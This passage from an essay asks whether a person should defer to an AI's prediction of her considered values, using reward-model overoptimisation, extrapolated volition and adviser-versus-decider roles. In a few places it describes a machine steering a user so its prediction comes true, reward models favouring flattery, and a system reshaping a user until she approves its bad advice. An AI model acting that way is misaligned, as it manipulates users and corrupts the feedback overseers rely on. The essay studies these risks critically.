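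In the last experiment, participants chose five times and saw the AI's prediction after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted they would take both boxes. More of them did so as the rounds went on, which made the AI look more accurate. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the second box was always empty for this group, so people also had an ordinary reason to start taking both.

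The experiments involved small stakes and didn't measure whether people were satisfied with their choices, but they suggest a problem with judging a machine by whether its predictions come true. Suppose Maya would have a 70% chance of moving if the machine told her she would move, and a 60% chance of staying if it told her she would stay. A machine rewarded for accuracy would tell her she would move, whichever city was better for her. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the prediction secret until she had chosen, but a machine that gives advice has to tell her something before she chooses.

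### Keeping the estimate uncertain

One remedy is for the machine to keep several estimates of Maya's values and be cautious when they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies a version that combines several reward models. For example, if three models score one plan 8, 8 and 7 and another 12, 9 and 2, the plans have the same average, but a cautious machine would choose the first because its lowest score is higher.

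Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to ask questions and to let Maya stop it, because her objection is evidence that its estimate is wrong. This reason gets weaker if the machine thinks she often makes mistakes. And if none of its candidate value functions is close to the truth, it could become confident in a wrong one.

Several estimates won't help if they share the same error. Three reward models trained on raters who enjoy flattery will probably all score the flattering answer highest.

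### Limiting the search

Developers can also stop optimising before the true score falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour, worked much like stopping early. It gave no better true score for the same amount of change from the original model. It is hard to know when to stop, because the reward model's score keeps rising even as the true score falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends checking the finished system with new human judgements and with prompts designed to make it fail.

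Marklund and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, if a machine has even a little information about people's values, some limited amount of optimisation does better than none. Their proof doesn't show how to find that amount in practice. A simpler safeguard, which follows from the work on heavy tails, is to cap the scores. If no plan can score more than 10, a plan that the machine overrates by 1,000 points has no advantage over one that deserves a 10.

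The machine could also avoid plans that are very different from anything in its data. People have already arranged much of their lives to suit themselves, so a drastic change would usually make things worse. But applied strictly, this rule would stop the machine from ever recommending a new city to someone who had always lived in the same one. It would do better to investigate an unfamiliar plan, for instance by suggesting that Maya spend a month in the new city first.

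With these limits, Premise 5 is plausible for a machine that compares a few fairly ordinary options, but not for one that searches as widely as it can for whatever Maya would rate highest, even if it predicts her ratings very well.

### Asking the person again

Developers can collect new ratings as the system changes and use them to train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the same total amount of optimisation, d, into k equal rounds with new ratings before each, then

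gain in true score = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, the gain is 4.2 after one round, 6.0 after two, 7.7 after four and 9.4 after eight. Each doubling adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) also says that repeated feedback helps, with diminishing returns.

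New ratings can correct a reward model that has misjudged unfamiliar answers. They are much less useful if the person makes the same mistake each time, or if the machine has changed her. If Maya's father only ever called when he felt cheerful, she would keep reporting that he was fine. After a year of undemanding videos, she would tell the machine that it had chosen well.

The developers should therefore also use evidence that the machine has had less chance to influence. They could compare Maya's answers with what she said before the year began. Her aunt could visit her father unannounced. The developers could also show Maya what the machine had predicted but not mentioned, such as that she would see her friends less often, and ask her to rate the plan again.

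## What a person would want on reflection, and whether to defer to a prediction of it

Suppose the machine predicts that Maya would want to take the job if she knew all the relevant facts and thought hard about them. She currently wants to stay. Premise 6 is that she has reason to rely on the machine's prediction. Whether that is true depends on exactly what the machine predicted and on what she would give up by following it.

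### Why defenders predict an improved self

A machine that perfectly predicted what Maya wants now would repeat her mistakes. If she wants to stay only because she wrongly thinks the new job involves constant travel, the machine would recommend staying. Defenders of the proposal therefore usually want the machine to predict her *extrapolated volition*, which is what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better.

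Fred and his boxes needed only one missing fact. For harder cases, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, lists three steps in Yudkowsky's version for a single person:

1. *More knowledge.* Maya learns how much travel the job involves.
2. *More arguments considered.* She thinks through points she hasn't yet considered, such as whether her father would hate to be the reason she stayed.
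3. *Better self-understanding.* She finds out, for example, that she is drawn to the job mainly because it would impress an old classmate.

The third step also adds some self-control, and Arbital notes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

Yudkowsky meant the idea for a superintelligence serving all of humanity, which would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. But he also described three ways one person's volition can be hard to extrapolate. *Spread* means the result is unpredictable. *Muddle* means it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain if you brought them a banana and also if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, Maya would readily agree once she heard it explained. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first, and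 at a long distance, she would find the result incomprehensible.

### Ideal advisers

Philosophers had already developed similar theories of what is good for a person. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. If Maya's wish to stay disappeared whenever she accurately pictured both working weeks, it would fail Brandt's test.

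Peter Railton added a refinement in 1986. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink, and the answer is clear fluids.

This differs from asking what the informed self would want for herself. A fully informed Maya would not need a trial month in the new city, because she would already know what living there was like. She might still want the actual Maya to spend a month there. A prediction of only what the informed Maya would want for herself would leave out this advice, which may be the most useful available.

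### Comparing lives from the inside

An adviser who compares two lives seems to need to know what each is like for the person living it. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single self could know this about all the lives a person might lead. Part of what it is like to grow up in an Amish community, for example, may be having little idea of the alternatives. Someone who remembered several other lives couldn't have that experience. The adviser might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that this would produce a reliable judge.

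Connie Rosati raised a related problem a year later. How someone experiences a life depends on her character, so an ambitious Maya would experience a quiet evening differently from a home-loving Maya. An adviser with one fixed character will misjudge the lives that suit another. If she has all of the characters, it is unclear whether she is still one person with a single opinion, or why the actual Maya should care what she thinks.

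These are strong objections to the claim that one adviser could rank every life a person might lead, but Maya is comparing only two, and she would start both with much the same character. A defender can also deny that the adviser has to live each life, since reports are sometimes enough. In the speed-dating experiment, women predicted their own enjoyment better from a stranger's rating than from a man's profile.

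Another reply is to replace the single adviser with a panel. The machine could predict what Maya would report after five years in the new city and what she would report after five years at home. If both versions of her favoured moving, that would be good evidence for it. But each might prefer the life she had lived, and the panel would then need a rule for weighing their opinions.

### The choice of route

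Even with every fact available, someone has to decide how Maya should reflect. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that this choice is a value judgement. He is criticising the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value.

This view gets much of its appeal from simple cases of missing information. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Most of his other examples are harder. Betty is passionate about a cause, but only because she wants to impress a friend. Francene's preferences among three cities are circular. To correct Betty or Francene, we have to decide which of her attitudes should take priority.

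We could avoid this decision if people had their values written down in their heads. Carlsmith imagines a robot with a slot containing the instruction to maximise paperclips. We could make the robot much better informed and check that the instruction stayed the same. People have no such slot, so on this view the result of reflection *constitutes* their values, and we can't check whether a way of reflecting has preserved them.

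Different ways of reflecting could lead a person to different conclusions. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist who learns that it would do the same to her. If her reflection includes reading the novel, she will end up thinking it showed her the truth, and if it doesn't, she will think she avoided being brainwashed. Maya might reach one conclusion if she first read memoirs by people who had left home, and another if she first talked to people who had cared for their parents, even if she eventually did both.

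One way to identify brainwashing is to check whether the influence would have worked whatever its content, as it would if the speaker could convince people of anything. But Carlsmith points out that people's attachments to their families and home towns are partly like this too. Maya would probably have loved a different father if he had raised her, and this is no reason to discount her love for the one she has.

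Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a route, and finds problems with each:

- *A neutral standard*, such as full information. This doesn't settle how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition, or whether to trust a calm mood more than an emotional one.
- *The person's present views about how to reflect.* These may conflict or be mistaken, and it is unclear why they should overrule everything else she wants.
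- *The improved self's views about how to reflect.* This is circular, and far too many routes would pass. Someone who had been through a brainwashing could easily approve of it afterwards.

It is also hard to say when reflection should stop. Carlsmith considers the proposal that his values are whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, and asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years.

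A defender can reply that the routes may converge. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible, but the claim would need evidence, and nobody can run the experiment. His more useful reply is that the routes may overlap enough without converging completely. He thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would want to devote his resources to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake whichever version we consulted.

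Suppose the machine simulates 100 routes of reflection for Maya. In 97 of them, she would rather live in either city than collapse from exhaustion. She prefers moving in 55 and staying in 45. The first result gives her a good reason to avoid exhaustion. The 55 to 45 split doesn't mean there is a 55% chance that moving is right, because it depends on which routes the developers chose to simulate. If they had included more memoirs by people who left home, the split might have been 70 to 30.

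A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested taking small steps, with the person approving each one before taking the next. Maya could correct her beliefs about the job, then choose whom to talk to, and then decide whether she needed more time. Carlsmith calls this reasonable. The reader concedes that even small steps involve value judgements, and that they help less once the most obvious problems have been dealt with.

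### An improved self who is a stranger

Carlsmith imagines his idealised self as "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy, because full information about the world wouldn't fit in a human brain. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines, which perform a computation that he can't explain to the original Joe. The computation isn't conscious, but galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness. He also says that it would be a terrible mistake for Joe to create a world of happy puppies instead.

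The original Joe has no clear reason to believe him. Carlsmith asks whether we would consult a superintelligent version of a dog before deciding to put the dog down. We could probably build one, but it would have so little in common with the dog that its opinion might be no evidence of what the dog valued.

Yudkowsky replies that we should trust an extrapolation less the further it reaches, and reduce the weight of its positive recommendations faster than that of its warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This is sensible when holding back sacrifices little and keeps the options open, as it does with cheesecake. It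 works less well for Maya, because if she heeds a warning against moving, the employer will give the job to someone else.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) replies instead that human values will change greatly over time anyway. The post is about the far future of civilisation, but the reply partly applies to Maya too, since she will probably be surprised by some of her opinions in thirty years. However, she will have reached those opinions by living through the years in between, and she could have resisted some of the changes along the way.

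To advise Maya about a job, a machine can predict what she would want after reading the contract, visiting the city and talking to her father, without simulating a vastly expanded version of her mind.

### Defining the answer by a process

"Knew more" and "reasoned better" are too vague to write into a program. *Indirect normativity*, Bostrom's term, is the strategy of specifying a process for finding the right values instead of listing the values themselves. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, in which the value of a world w is

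U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

An AI would then choose the action with the highest expected U.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a definition exact. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarises it, his proposal first makes a mathematical model of one human brain, then specifies an environment in which that simulated person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. U is whatever value function the person finally produces.

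U has a definite meaning even if nobody runs the simulation, just as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ is definite even though nobody could count them. The AI would try to estimate what the simulated person would conclude, much as Maya can often guess what she would think after another week.

Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

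The definition is exact only after someone has made many choices, such as whose brain to model and how long to let the person think. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that these technical decisions conceal value judgements. It gives the example of whether the simulated person should get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, which is a reason to leave it out, but people's empathy depends partly on their capacity to suffer. The objection seems right, although an exact definition at least lets critics find those judgements.

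The choice of brain is easy in Maya's case, because it should be hers. But a Maya who had spent centuries thinking alone might be a poor guide to whether the present Maya should change jobs next month. In later work, Christiano moved towards a definition based on people much like those who actually exist, who live in the real world and pass the judgement on to their own future selves. Each person then differs only slightly from the one before, though these differences can still add up to a large change.

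### When the choice changes the person choosing

Moving might also change what Maya values, and reflecting beforehand, however long, is not the same as having moved. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such choices in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without having it, such as what an unfamiliar fruit tastes like. It is *personally transformative* if it changes your central preferences or your sense of who you are. Paul's best-known everyday example is having a first child, which is often both.

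Paul argues that people can't make these choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would value it. They don't know what the outcome will be like for them, and their values may be different once they are living with it.

A good predictor could help with the first difficulty. Maya could use it to learn how people like her felt after moving, which may be more reliable than her imagination. Paul is wary of replacing a person's own perspective with such statistics, because the person's decision about their life would then no longer rest on their own understanding of it. Maya can reduce this worry by treating the statistics as one of the facts she considers.

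The predictor can't remove the second difficulty by being more accurate. Suppose it correctly predicts how three versions of Maya would rate the two lives out of 10:

| Who is judging | Moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Maya now | 5 | 7 |
| Maya after five years in the new city | 8 | 4 |
| Maya after five years at home | 4 | 8 |

Whether Maya moves or stays, she will be glad of it later and will think the machine was right to recommend it. The machine could go by her present values, which favour staying, but that rule would also have kept her from learning the cello.

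Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Maya can answer that without knowing how she would rate the result. A machine could predict her answer, but the prediction would depend on how curious she is and would be little help in judging which city is better for her. A trial month would teach her something about the city, but it would be too short to show how five years there might change her.

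### Whether an accurate prediction is a reason

The simplest argument for deference is that the machine makes fewer mistakes. Suppose Maya judges questions like this correctly 60% of the time and the machine 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, the machine will be right in

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%

of cases. If she knows nothing else about the disagreement, she should expect to do better by following the machine.

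Bentham's Bulldog makes the stronger claim that if you know a wiser and more reflective version of you would want to bring something about, you have a reason to bring it about now. This is plausible when the wiser self differs from you in knowledge. If the informed Maya wants to move because the job involves little travel, the actual Maya has a reason to move, and the machine can simply tell her about the travel.

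Deferring to an improved self is less plausible when that self has different concerns. Suppose the machine's improved Maya wants to move because, after much reflection, she no longer cares about spending evenings with her father. The actual Maya does care, and it is hard to see why she should give up those evenings because a hypothetical person would. Carlsmith mentions a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to.

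Maya should therefore ask the machine which changes to its model of her led to its answer. She has a strong reason to reconsider if the answer changes as soon as the machine corrects her beliefs about travel, and a weaker one if it changes only after the machine has simulated years of reflection. In the second case, she may also want to know which books the machine assumed she would read.

A prediction can be useful even when the machine can't explain it. People reasonably follow doctors whose reasoning they can't reproduce. But patients can rely on a doctor's record with earlier patients, whereas Maya won't be able to detect some of the machine's errors from her own experience. Bad advice, like the year of undemanding videos, could leave her approving of it.

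Another argument for Maya deciding for herself is that her choice may help determine her values. Carlsmith describes people as unfinished and thinks they settle some of their values by choosing, much as Chang thinks they can commit themselves in a hard choice. If Maya hasn't yet decided whether her career or living near her father comes first, following a prediction of what she would decide isn't the same as deciding it. This argument applies to a few important decisions, not to everyday ones such as whether to watch another episode at eleven o'clock.

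Finally, control over her life is one of the things Maya values, so an accurate value function has to include it. Suppose moving would be worth 66 to her and staying 62, and having the machine decide would take away 6 points. If the machine knows that moving is better and imposes it, the result is worth 60. If Maya decides and has a 60% chance of choosing correctly, the expected value is

0.6 × 66 + 0.4 × 62 = 64.4.

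Leaving the decision to her is therefore better by the machine's own estimate of her values, even though she will get it wrong four times in ten. If the wrong option would instead lead to a collapse worth 10, her deciding would be worth only 0.6 × 66 + 0.4 × 10 = 43.6, and it would be better for the machine to decide. The authority the machine should have depends on how bad a mistake would be, as well as how often each of them makes one.

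### Adviser, default or decider

Maya could use the predictor in three ways. As an *adviser*, it gives her information and recommendations, but nothing happens until she acts. As a *default*, it acts unless she overrules it. As a *decider*, it acts whether or not she agrees.

The accuracy of a default depends on whether Maya knows when to overrule it. Suppose she is right 60% of the time overall, and the machine is right 70% of the time, whether or not she feels sure. She overrules it only when she feels sure. In the first column of the table below, she feels sure about 40% of decisions and is right on 75% of those, but she is right only half the time on the rest. In the second, she feels sure about 80% of decisions but is right on only 62.5% of those.

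| Who decides | Her confidence is a good guide | She is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Maya alone | 60% | 60% |
| The machine, unless she feels sure | 72% | 64% |
| The machine alone | 70% | 70% |

If her confidence is a good guide to whether she is right, the default does better than either she or the machine would alone. If she is overconfident, the default still improves on her own judgement, but she overrules the machine too often. The speed-dating study suggests this is a risk, since most of the women preferred the less accurate source of information. A machine that only advised her would do as well as the default if she followed its advice by the same rule, and worse if she habitually ignored it.

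A default suits her evenings fairly well. The machine could lock the app at eleven and let her unlock it after a two-minute wait. She would face the same choice many times, each mistake would do little harm, and she could compare how she felt after evenings when she unlocked the app and evenings when she didn't. If she kept unlocking it and was glad she had, the machine should stop locking it.

Having the machine accept by default, stopping only if Maya objected, would be a bad way to handle the job offer. People often leave a default in place because they are busy or undecided, so she might end up moving to another city without ever having chosen to go. If the move then changed her values, she might no longer want to reverse it, even though she would have refused at the time.

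A decider makes most sense when the person can't decide, as with a patient in a coma, or doesn't want to. Maya may be happy for a machine to choose which emails are spam. She could also ask it in advance to stop her from doing something she expects to regret, though she would then be using her own judgement to limit her later choices. Before AIs get larger powers, Bentham's Bulldog wants them to show that they can make good low-stakes decisions, and then wants a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them. The same order would make sense for one person. But a good record with bedtimes wouldn't show that the machine could judge a choice that changes what Maya cares about.

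The machine should advise her on the job decision. It could correct her beliefs about the travel, tell her how people in similar positions felt after moving, and warn her that splitting the week would probably exhaust her. It could also tell her that her present values slightly favour staying, that she would probably come to prefer whichever life she chose, and that it can't tell her which of those judgements should count. She could then ask the employer for another month and spend some of it in the new city.
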